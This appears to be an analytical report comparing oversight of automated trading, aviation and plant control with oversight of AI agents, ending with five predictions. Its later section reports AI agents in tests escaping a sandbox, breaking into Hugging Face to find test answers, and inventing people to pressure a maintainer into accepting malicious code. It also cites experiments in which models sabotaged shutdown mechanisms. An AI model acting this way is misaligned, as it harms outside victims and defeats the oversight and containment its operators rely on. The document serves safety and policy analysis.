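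A trading agent typically gathers prices and news, compares them with stored experience, reasons about what to do and outputs an order. It then uses the result of the trade to make its next decision, as Xia, You and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Trading*. The order must still pass through a broker, whose automatic limits under the US market access rule apply no matter who or what wrote it.

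Bonabi, who founded a compliance software company, sees little need for new rules. He argues that customers have used automated strategies for decades and that AI merely lets them give instructions in plain English. He still expects a broker to restrict the agent's permissions and to keep records of the customer's request, the AI's interpretation and the final order. He accepts that the legal questions become harder when an agent chooses investments itself.

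The inherited checks protect the broker and the market better than they protect the customer. If an agent misreads an instruction and sells a customer's entire $20,000 holding in a large company, the order passes every check. It is small, has a normal price, needs no credit and doesn't duplicate another order, and none of the checks compares it with what the customer wanted.

A limit inside the agent, such as a cap on how much it may sell in a day, could catch some of these mistakes. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. None of the seven designs with published code enforced a limit on losses or positions outside the model. One design, TradingAgents, takes more than 240 seconds to reach a decision. In the Flash Crash, it could have started deciding before the steepest part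 of the fall and finished after prices had begun to recover.

These omissions stand out because US and EU rules between them require order limits and kill switches, though the rules apply to brokers and trading firms, not to researchers who publish a design. None of the seven code releases could place a real order, so anyone connecting one to a market would have to add that ability and could add limits at the same time. Xia and colleagues found a related gap, with order execution reported for only 47 of the 80 systems in their main sample. The review is therefore evidence of what builders may copy, but provides little evidence about the controls inside Robinhood's or eToro's products.

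Such controls may also be missing outside universities. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether many of them might make the same trades at once.

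Wang and Saxena tested that possibility in a simulated market. When they added 400 agents that sold as prices fell, a crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the model removed the extra fall. The size of the effect depends on the simulation's design, and real customers will not all use the same model. But a broker that checks each order separately could still approve every one of those sales.

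## What the cases have in common and what they predict

Coding agents have been in wide use for less than two years, too short a time to show how people will end up overseeing them. The older industries have a longer record. The first table compares the decisions in all eight cases and who bears the consequences of a bad one.

| Case | Time available for a decision | Number of decisions | Who bears the loss |
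|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange | Under a second by 2009 | More than 900 trades a second, all venues | Investors who get a worse price |
| Flash Crash | Milliseconds to seconds | One sale of 75,000 contracts, which an algorithm split up | Investors who sold low, unless exchanges cancelled the trade |
| Knight Capital | About a second before positions passed $2 million | Over 4 million trades in 45 minutes | Knight |
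| Airline crews | Seconds for a collision warning, hours for a route | A few at a time for two pilots | People on board, then the airline |
| 737 MAX | Four seconds, in the guidance | One fault that could return every few seconds | People on board, then Boeing |
| Plant control rooms | Usually minutes or longer | Up to three process units for one operator | Workers, then the owner |
| Safety shutdown systems | Seconds to hours | Perhaps one real emergency in many years | Workers and neighbours, then the owner |
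| AI agents | As long as the agent waits, or none in automatic modes | 720 requests per 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot | The user or employer, sometimes outsiders |

The second table shows what took over from the person, and why.

| Case | Where the person now sits | Control that replaced the person | Who required it | Before or after a major loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange | Sets price limits and strategies in advance; brokers work the auctions | Order limits and price bounds | The exchange | Before |
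| Flash Crash | Supervises the algorithms | Automatic trading pauses | CME for futures; exchanges and the SEC for shares | Before for futures, after for shares |
| Knight Capital | Sets limits and can disconnect a system | Pre-trade risk controls | The SEC | Rule before, working control after |
| Airline crews | Two pilots supervise | Automatic navigation and engine control, collision warnings | Manufacturers; Congress for the warnings | Mostly before; warnings after |
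| 737 MAX | Two pilots supervise, now with training | Sensor comparison and a cap on MCAS | The FAA | After |
| Plant control rooms | One operator supervises many loops | Automatic control and alarms | Owners; industry bodies set alarm targets | Alarm targets after |
| Safety shutdown systems | Sets trip points, tests and resets | Independent automatic shutdown | Standards bodies and regulators | Standard before Buncefield, stricter enforcement after |
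| AI agents | Monitors and handles blocked actions | Sandboxes and reviewing models | AI companies and some customers | Before any known loss of similar size |

### Which decisions people gave up first

People may leave the loop first where decisions are fast, numerous and easy to score, so that someone can tell quickly and with little effort whether a decision was right. The trading cases fit this pattern because an exchange's computer matches thousands of orders while a person reads one, and anyone can check the result against the rule that ranks orders by price and then time. Control loops in plants fit too, because a controller adjusts its valve constantly and its error is the distance from the set point. Coding agents are similar, since automatic tests score much of their work.

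The remaining cases suggest that ease of scoring matters most. Navigators and flight engineers had tasks with definite answers, though their decisions were not especially fast. A plant's safety system may act once in many years, so the number of decisions does not explain why it was automated. Even MCAS responded to one measured angle. People mostly kept work that is hard to score, such as diverting a flight for a sick passenger, restarting a refinery unit or handling unusual demand at the closing auction.

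The 737 MAX is an exception to the pattern of automating decisions that must be made quickly. Boeing automated the nose-down movement but left pilots to recognise and correct a false one within seconds, a task Bainbridge would have given to a machine.

A score can also measure the wrong thing. The selling algorithm in the Flash Crash met its target of 9% of trading volume while the market ran out of buyers. Efficiency was one motive for removing people from trading floors. Another, according to the UK government's *Impersonal efficiency and dangers of a fully automated securities exchange*, was mistrust of brokers and specialists. The paper argues that the automated markets lost informal norms and human judgement, and that impersonal markets are not always better.

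### Automatic limits and the people who set them

In six of the eight cases, a fixed automatic limit took over part of the person's job. The two exceptions are airline crews, where a second pilot is still the main check on the first, and control rooms, where an alarm only prompts an operator to act. AI agents partly fit this pattern, because some of the checks on them, such as sandboxes, are fixed limits, while others, such as reviewing models, are not.

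A limit moves human judgement to the earlier moment when somebody chooses the number, and that choice can get worse over time. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, calls this "governance drift". Staff widen a limit to reduce interruptions and never tighten it again, as Citigroup did with its price threshold after March 2020. The institute also cites the investment firm Two Sigma, which settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025 after a researcher changed live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. Firms therefore need checks on the people who can change a limit as well as on the machine.

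An agent's permissions can drift as well as its settings. The blogger meelod, in *Useful Is Not Governable*, describes how an assistant slowly gains powers through changes that don't look reckless on their own, as when someone adds a plug-in, connects a database or automates the last click because the manual step feels slow. Citigroup's drift was in one number, which a reviewer could have found in a settings file, but a reviewer of an agent would have to examine every connection it has acquired.

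### What prompted the controls

These controls came more from losses and regulators than from customers. Price bands for shares, the MCAS redesign and the alarm targets all followed accidents or market crashes. The SEC proposed the market access rule four months before the Flash Crash, so in that case regulators acted before the relevant loss. But a rule does not guarantee a working control, and Knight's controls failed while the market access rule was in force.

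Private firms sometimes adopted controls first, usually when the controls also saved money or time. CME's pause reduced the need to cancel trades. A third sensor in a plant prevents costly false shutdowns, and automatic review spares programmers hundreds of prompts. The New York Stock Exchange's price bounds had no such benefit for traders who wanted speed, and the exchange soon loosened them.

Some firms may see the risk without outside pressure. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a Bank of England speech about trading systems built on deep learning, Jonathan Hall said that trading firms were "rightly cautious" and shared many of the regulator's concerns because they cared about performance. He was discussing systems that firms might use in future, so his remark doesn't show whether firms would stay cautious once rivals started to profit from them.

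Buyers rarely demand safeguards directly. A few foreign airlines asked Boeing about simulator training, but they lacked the information to argue for it. At least one software company balked at letting agents run without permission checks because it could see the risk for itself.

### Responsibility without information or time

The people who stayed were often responsible for outcomes they could not control. Knight's staff watched a delayed screen, the Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS, and the operator at Texas City saw a reading that showed the level falling while the tower was filling. At Milford Haven, the operators had plenty of information but no time to read it. Hiring more people to monitor these systems may also be difficult. *Keeping the robots honest*, an article for financial risk managers, reported a shortage of people able to monitor algorithmic trading.

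Floor brokers at the New York Stock Exchange are a clear exception, because their later deadline gives them both information and time. Pilots on an ordinary flight are usually in a similar position. Citigroup's trader does not fit the pattern well, because the trader approved the order even though the final screen showed an accurate total.

Mitchell and colleagues find that users of AI agents bear almost all of the burden of oversight. Companies and policymakers tell users to review outputs and prevent harm, but the software has few of the tools they would need to do so. Official frameworks list what an overseer must be able to do, such as interpret the system's output and override it, but seldom cover whether a person could do these things at each decision.

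### Gwern on competition

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the fullest argument that competition removes people from the decision loop. A *tool AI* only gives advice, which a person carries out, while an *agent AI* acts by itself. Gwern applies *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process.

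The pressure grows as the machine improves. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes on a task and waits two minutes for approval:

- The task takes 12 minutes, and removing the approval saves 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%.
- If the agent becomes ten times faster, the task takes 1 + 2 = 3 minutes.
- Removing the approval now saves 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%.

The person is no slower than before, but waiting for them now takes up four times as large a share of the total time. Gwern adds that people also stop contributing. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, human mistakes, even misplaced clicks, increasingly decided games. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI laboratories build agents because users want them and it makes business sense.

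This argument fits the New York Stock Exchange well. Algorithms now account for 60–70% of trades, according to estimates cited by LSE. The argument fits the cockpit badly because a second pilot adds no time to a flight, so Amdahl's law gives an airline no reason to remove one. Gwern doubts that pilots make flying safer on balance, because human error now causes most accidents. But accident statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevent, and European researchers could not show that one pilot would be as safe as two.

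Gwern also attributes Knight's loss to having few people in the loop. That explains why nobody stopped the orders by hand, but not why no machine did. Enforcing a limit would have added only a tiny delay, and Knight had already chosen what the limit should be. Competition can make a human check impractical while an automatic one remains practical. Gwern concedes that law, rare disasters and failures that strike many systems at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and those forces account for much of what limited automation in the cases here. Gwern's further claim that agents learn better because they can choose their own data has no parallel in the industrial cases.

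### Narayanan and Kapoor on control without approval

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Gwern about approval but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that a person who must review every action either starts approving them without real scrutiny or loses out to a less safe competitor. But they treat this as one extreme form of oversight and describe several options between it and full trust in the machine: audits, monitoring, automatic shutdown, reversible actions and *least privilege*, which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

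"AI as Normal Technology" points out that when a task demands superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts with narrow tools and people keep control of the whole system. Safety instrumented systems in industrial plants work this way, which supports the paper's claim that people can keep control without being in every loop.

The cases give less support to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that market forces will drive most of the shift towards control. They argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They accept that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, for example in steamboats, mining and meatpacking. They attribute these races to companies pushing the cost of accidents onto others, and say that they end once regulation makes companies pay.

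Knight, BP and Boeing are a problem for that explanation, because they stood to lose large sums and still did not act in time. Companies like these also need inspections and tests that reveal the danger while they are still making money.

Their main evidence from AI is the market for self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, did better than Cruise and Uber, which had worse safety records. They believe safety caused the difference. But Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence, not because customers chose its competitors, and four companies are a small sample.

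Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. Trading firms did hire compliance and risk staff, but plants went from two operators to one while adding control loops. Some critics reject the comparison with earlier technology. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that AI may be different enough to need urgent technical progress on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If AI systems become much more capable than people assisted by AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, limits that people design may no longer hold.

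### Lessons that writers draw from trading

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the Flash Crash to argue that when events move too fast for people, safety functions must already be in place and act automatically. He notes that automation helped end the crash as well as cause it, because CME's designers had foreseen the need for a pause. He adds that a program will keep following a normally sound assumption after it has become false, as the selling algorithm did. He cautions that the programs involved were not sophisticated and posed a fundamentally different threat from the one his book addresses.

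The pause is limited evidence because it covered a single contract on a single exchange, and most shares had no equivalent. The sociologist Christian Borch questions the impact often attributed to the crash and suggests that it attracts so much attention because accounts of it draw on familiar fears of technology and herding. Its fame is therefore a poor guide to how much we can learn from it. CME's pause still shows that designers can prepare for a failure that happens too fast for people to respond, if they can describe beforehand what it will look like.

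In an essay, meelod draws on finance for questions to ask about any agent: what it can do, where its hard limits are, who owns those limits and what happens when something goes wrong. meelod proposes sorting actions into those an agent may propose, prepare, carry out with approval, or never take, and treats a kill switch as part of the design. To stop an agent, a company has to know where it is running, which passwords it holds and what it has already changed. Knight's engineers could not have answered the equivalent questions about their router on the morning it failed.

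As meelod acknowledges, trading limits are hard to apply to other kinds of work because they depend on an obvious unit. A broker can cap a position in dollars, but a misleading medical summary or an unfair hiring decision may do slow harm that doesn't show up in any price. The trading cases suggest questions to ask about such work, but they don't provide a numerical limit to enforce.

### Five predictions about agent oversight

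If the patterns carry over, the next few years should look like this:

1. By the end of 2028, most users of coding agents will review plans and finished changes but not routine commands, while people will still approve large payments, contracts and other actions that are hard to reverse. This is wrong if the main coding agents return to approval of each command by default, or if companies drop approval for large payments as readily as they did for code.
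2. After serious losses, companies will add fixed limits outside the model more often than they add approval steps. This is wrong if public accounts of the first ten such losses mostly give new human approvals as the main remedy.
3. In most sectors, binding rules that require independent limits on agents will come after a public loss in that sector. This is wrong if regulators or insurers in most sectors where agents spend money or run equipment impose them first.
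4. Investigators of agent accidents will usually find a person who was formally responsible but had an inaccurate picture or too little time. This is wrong if the overseer usually had both good information and time, or if most companies had made nobody responsible.
5. By the end of 2030, many agents that each stay within their own limits will together cause at least one costly failure. This is wrong if no such failure occurs although agents have come to place a large share of orders or payments.

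The first prediction is the most likely to come true and the least informative, because coding agents' default settings have already moved in that direction. Only its second half, about payments and contracts, is a real test.

Some proposals already fit the second prediction. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) suggests capping how much an agent's digital wallet may spend, registering those wallets, and creating a way to flag unusual payments. Authorities could also prepare to cut off agents in high-risk situations. The article says regulators could relax these measures if the fears prove overstated. The history of trading limits suggests that regulators would relax the measures after a quiet period, whether or not the danger had passed.

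The third prediction could fail soon. According to *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), a machine-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor, deputy governor Sarah Breeden has warned that trading agents could set off a financial meltdown if they all act the same way. According to the same summary, the Bank is researching kill switches and wants international rules updated. A binding rule adopted before any such meltdown would count against the prediction in finance, although regulators have acted early there before, with the market access rule.

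Breeden's warning also bears on the fifth prediction, as does one from Gary Gensler, a former SEC chair. According to Lawfare, Gensler expected that people looking back on a crisis, perhaps in the late 2020s, would find that everyone had relied on one model or one data source. Brokers would not detect that shared dependence by checking individual orders.

### How much eight chosen cases can support

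The eight cases are not all independent. The three trading cases come from one country's markets within about six years, under the same regulator, and Texas City appears in the history of both control rooms and safety systems. If a pattern had a 50% chance of appearing in each case, it would appear in all eight independent cases 1 time in 256. With only three independent industries, it would appear in all three 1 time in 8, which is too often to rule out coincidence.

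The choice of cases particularly biases the finding that controls follow losses. Suppose 90 of 100 companies install a limit without prompting, and two of the other ten have a disaster. Inquiries examine those two and correctly report that both added the limit afterwards. A reader of the inquiries would conclude that companies wait for a disaster, although nine in ten did not. The same bias affects the finding about responsible people who lacked information or time, since nobody publishes a report on an operator who had both and prevented an accident.

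The patterns also came from the cases, so their fit with the cases is not an independent test. AI agents are the closest thing to an independent test, but their record is short and much of it comes from the companies that sell them.

A single well-documented case can still refute a universal claim. Knight shows that a company that bears its own losses will not always pay to prevent them. The second pilot shows that decades of cost pressure do not always remove every person, and CME's pause shows that an effective control can come before a disaster. The cases can also show step by step how a failure happens, which helps a designer even if its frequency is unknown.

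To estimate how often companies adopt controls unprompted, a researcher would have to choose from all industries that automated, including those where nothing went wrong. Lifts, telephone exchanges and railway signals all lost human operators and would be good candidates. The researcher would first record when each control was introduced, then look up the accidents. Finding failures that a limit stopped before they drew public attention would also require insurers' claims files and companies' own near-miss reports.

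## Where AI agents differ from industrial automation

The histories of trading, aviation and process control can guide oversight of AI agents only if the controls they describe also work on agents. Fixed limits, shutdown systems and certification depend on features of a tank, an aircraft or an order router that an agent may lack. Two incidents in July 2026 tested some of these controls.

### The July 2026 incidents

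OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

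The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident later that month. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents did not escape from a sandbox.

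In both tests, the organisations had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions of these models, so the incidents do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Much of the evidence also comes from the organisations responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the early warning signs in May.

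### Hazards that nobody can list in advance

Fixed limits are less effective for AI agents than for industrial equipment, because somebody has to foresee a hazard to set a limit on it. An engineer can list most of the ways a storage tank could overflow and choose a trip point for its level, but an agent with a web browser and a command line can do almost anything a person could do with them. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it to target people.

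A company can instead list the actions an agent can take, since a model's tool calls have no effect until an ordinary program carries them out, as Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026). If that program can only issue refunds of up to $50, the company does not need to foresee every reason the model might request one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) bases legal compliance on a similar inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

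This answer works well for an agent with a few narrow permissions but badly for one with open internet access, because that single permission covers both downloading a program and deceiving a stranger. An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that are each permitted. Perez cites a study in which a monitor that looked for such sequences caught about 95% of violations, on average almost four steps early. Companies that give agents broad permissions therefore need monitoring as well as fixed limits.

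### Stopping halfway through a task

Cutting off an agent's access partway through a task may leave the work in a worse state than letting it finish, so a stop button is a weaker safeguard if nobody has planned for the unfinished work. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customers to a new billing system, and someone stops it after it has opened 600 new accounts and closed 400 of the old ones. 200 customers now have two accounts and may receive two bills.

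An aircraft in flight has no immediate safe state either, but regulators were still able to ground the 737 MAX in March 2019 by letting aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". A system can also become dangerous after it is stopped. In 2013 firefighters put out a fire on a parked oil train in Quebec and shut down its locomotive, which had been supplying the air brakes. The train later rolled into Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Canadian and US regulators responded with rules for securing parked trains, as Perez recounts.

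Agents are therefore not the only automated systems that lack a general safe state. But every flight ends in a landing, whereas an agent's safe stopping point depends on the task. In the billing example, the software could finish or reverse the current customer's move before stopping, so that nobody had two accounts. Coding agents are easier to stop because developers can usually undo their changes. Making agents safe to stop therefore takes extra engineering work for each kind of task, and companies that skip it will be afraid to stop their agents.

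### Monitors with the same blind spots

A reviewing model that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent adds less protection than you would expect from its error rate alone, just as a plant gains little from an alarm that relies on the same faulty sensor as the controller.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another dataset, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as capability rose,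 and warned of correlated failures in oversight.

Models that choose the same wrong answers in a quiz may not miss the same dangerous commands, because a reviewing model has a different task from the agent and designers can give it different information. After the July incident, OpenAI ran its existing reviewing model on recordings of the agents' work and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI's current monitors of *chain of thought*, the text a model produces while working through a problem, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for the investigation, so this result may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, but it still shows that a company's models do not all miss the same things.

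As with a plant's sensors, it is dangerous to assume that two monitors fail independently without measuring whether they do. A company can insert dangerous actions, as Anthropic did in its test of auto mode, and count how many get past both monitors. If too many do, a fixed spending limit may help more than another monitoring model.

### Certification and rapid change

Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to service less than three weeks after withdrawing it, whereas Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months while regulators reviewed a redesign. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using it and the related Mythos 5, citing a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a classifier to block the known method and restored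 Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to Perez.

That speed weakens certification, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. The 1981 inquiry into cockpit crews could examine 14 years of flights by two-pilot jets, whereas an AI company may replace a model before anyone has observed it for 14 weeks. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt write in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU's AI Act also assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace.

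Fast replacement has benefits too. A company can correct a dangerous fault in every copy of an agent within days. Regulators have already used this ability with cars. A 2023 US recall of about two million Teslas was a software update, and the cars stayed on the road. A busy agent also takes many actions, so its developer can gather evidence much faster than an airline can. A company may be able to keep the same limits around the model when the model changes.

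But those limits can become outdated, as Citigroup's price threshold did. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit this quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Periodic certification is therefore a poor fit for agents. Companies would do better to repeat their tests on each new version of an agent and to review the agent's permissions whenever it becomes much more capable.

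### Losses that fall on outsiders

A firm has less commercial reason to pay for controls if outsiders bear the loss. Knight Capital lost its own money in 2012, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because Knight was the exception among the industrial cases in bearing the losses from its own mistakes. The people killed at Texas City were contractors, and those killed in the MAX crashes were mostly passengers. The risk of losing its own money did not make Knight careful. OpenAI's incident also hurt OpenAI, which paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called "significant cost and delays".

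A more lasting problem is that the victim may not know whose agent caused the harm. At Texas City, it was clear which company owned the refinery. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents four days later. If an agent's operator never investigates, or has a reason to stay silent, the victim has nobody to sue and an insurer has nobody to charge. Liability can encourage firms to control their agents only if someone can trace an agent's actions to its operator.

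### Agents that work around a barrier

An AI agent may look for a way past a safety barrier that blocks the result it is working towards, whereas a chemical reaction does not look for a way past a shutdown valve. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents combined previously unknown weaknesses in a service that the sandbox relied on.

A failure rate that is safe in industrial equipment can be unsafe against AI agents that search for weaknesses. A safety valve that fails one time in 10,000 and faces one emergency a decade will probably never fail in service. But if a barrier has a flaw that one attempt in 10,000 would find, 1,000 agents that each make 60 independent attempts have a better than 99% chance between them of finding it. If the agents share their discoveries, one success is enough for all of them.

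Engineers in the industrial cases designed their protections against chance faults and human error, not against a machine that searches for ways around them. The nearest equivalents are defences against hostile people, such as the cybersecurity rules that now cover plant safety systems, the target of the Triton attackers. Perez also cites Volkswagen, where people programmed cars to cheat emissions tests. In both cases, investigators could look for the people responsible.

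The July incident is evidence that agents can defeat containment, but not that they will resist being switched off. Perez treats it as evidence of both, but the agents were trying to complete a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they resisted a shutdown. Other evidence of resistance is mixed. In laboratory experiments that Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In more realistic scenarios, resistance appeared in about 16% of cases and was among the least common forms of misbehaviour. Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm from before the summer of 2026. He classed only two as resistance, and neither is a clear case of a system working against its own shutdown. One was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic despite attempts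 to correct it.

Perez's best answer is to stop the software that carries out the model's requests, since revoking a password or cutting a connection works no matter what the model produces. This is sound advice, but the sandbox was also software outside the model, and it failed. Such a barrier has to withstand attacks as well as accidental faults, and its owner has to assume it may have undiscovered flaws.

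Developers can also make agents less likely to test the barrier. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task appears impossible. In a later test, the instructions and surrounding software from its public product reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. When estimating risk, a company should not treat this reduction and the sandbox as independent protections, because whatever leads an agent to ignore its instructions may also lead it to attack the sandbox.

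People outside AISI's test prevented its worst outcomes. A software maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that these outcomes were sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding them depended on human vigilance. The maintainer was in a better position to review the code than most agent users are, because the maintainer knew the project and could take time to examine one suspicious change.

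### What makes agents easier to oversee

Agents are in some ways easier to investigate than industrial machines, because their developers can record every instruction, action and result, along with much of the text that led to each action. After AISI discovered the first case, it searched all 122 runs for similar behaviour. OpenAI could run a new monitor on recorded work to see whether the monitor would have raised an alarm. Boeing, by contrast, had to put pilots in a simulator to learn how they would respond to MCAS.

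Complete records help only if someone reads them in time. OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluations that led to the breach. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of those findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had not acted on several such signs. Knight had likewise recorded its router's error in 97 emails, which its staff did not treat as warnings.

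Developers can also simulate rare emergencies cheaply, rehearsing thousands of them with an agent on a copy of a company's software, whereas BP's managers balked at buying simulators for their operators. But a model may behave differently if it detects a test. AISI could not determine when its agents were treating the exercise as fiction, which makes both good and bad behaviour in a simulation harder to interpret.

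People can give an agent instructions in plain language, including reasons and exceptions that would be hard to build into a valve. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. Adding them takes almost no effort, but it does not prevent an agent from disobeying. In the shutdown experiments that Perez describes, most models became more likely to resist shutdown when researchers moved the instruction to allow it into the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's.

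Many agent tasks are slow enough for a person to step in. The unauthorised activity at AISI lasted about three days, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert. At OpenAI, a monitor would have given staff more than a day to intervene. Both organisations had plenty of time to act but were slow to notice.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they can no longer let it continue by default. A London railway rule book of 1898 applied a similar principle, telling drivers who had passed over a warning charge on the track to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Thirty minutes would still have been far too long at Knight. OpenAI aims eventually to shut down severe cases automatically.

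### The legal duty to be able to stop an agent

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the clearest legal requirement for a stop function. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including this one, until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

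Even then, many agents will fall outside the rule. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system counts as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or is intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Nannini and colleagues class an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not an ordinary coding agent. The law will therefore require a stop function for the recruitment agent, but may not require one for a coding agent that can delete a company's database. The Act classifies systems by their intended use, although an agent's danger depends heavily on what it has permission to do.

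The Act also leaves open who should press the stop button and on what evidence. Companies that use a high-risk system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Under the Act, public authorities can act against a system's presence on the market, but Perez finds that they cannot order a halt to one in operation. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies he examined, seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, and only three of those (the EU Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam) apply to a system while it is running.

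Perez argues that people usually lack the legal authority to stop a system, not the technology. In 972 of his 1,213 incidents, nobody stopped the system. He judged that a stop was possible but missing in 632 of those, because of a legal gap in 506 and a technical gap in 126. The two AI models that first classified the incidents agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases. He also counted harms from deepfakes as legal gaps, which raised the legal count. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five, so the models sometimes made the same error.

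The pattern reverses for agents. The missing element was technical in 30 of the 35 autonomous systems in this group. Most of these were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, so the finding is weak evidence about coding or office agents. It suggests that a law giving someone authority to stop an agent will achieve little unless the developer has built a way to stop it.

People may not use a stop button even when they have one. In the other 340 incidents that were not stopped, a stop button was available. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but a Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez found that they did so only about 3% of the time. Agents may also obey the wrong person. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative powers to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

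Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at each place where someone could halt an agent, including the infrastructure it runs on. He also wants emergency powers over that infrastructure for public authorities, access to the necessary evidence for supervisors, and backup measures for when a stop fails. These proposals address Hugging Face's problem, which was that it could defend its own systems but could not switch off agents running on OpenAI's computers. They would also let a mistaken order interrupt many unrelated services at once.

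A company could adopt a smaller measure, based on California's rules for oil refineries, without waiting for legislation. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and the qualified operator in charge order one. A similar right could have helped the OpenAI team that noticed unauthorised activity in May. OpenAI now says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
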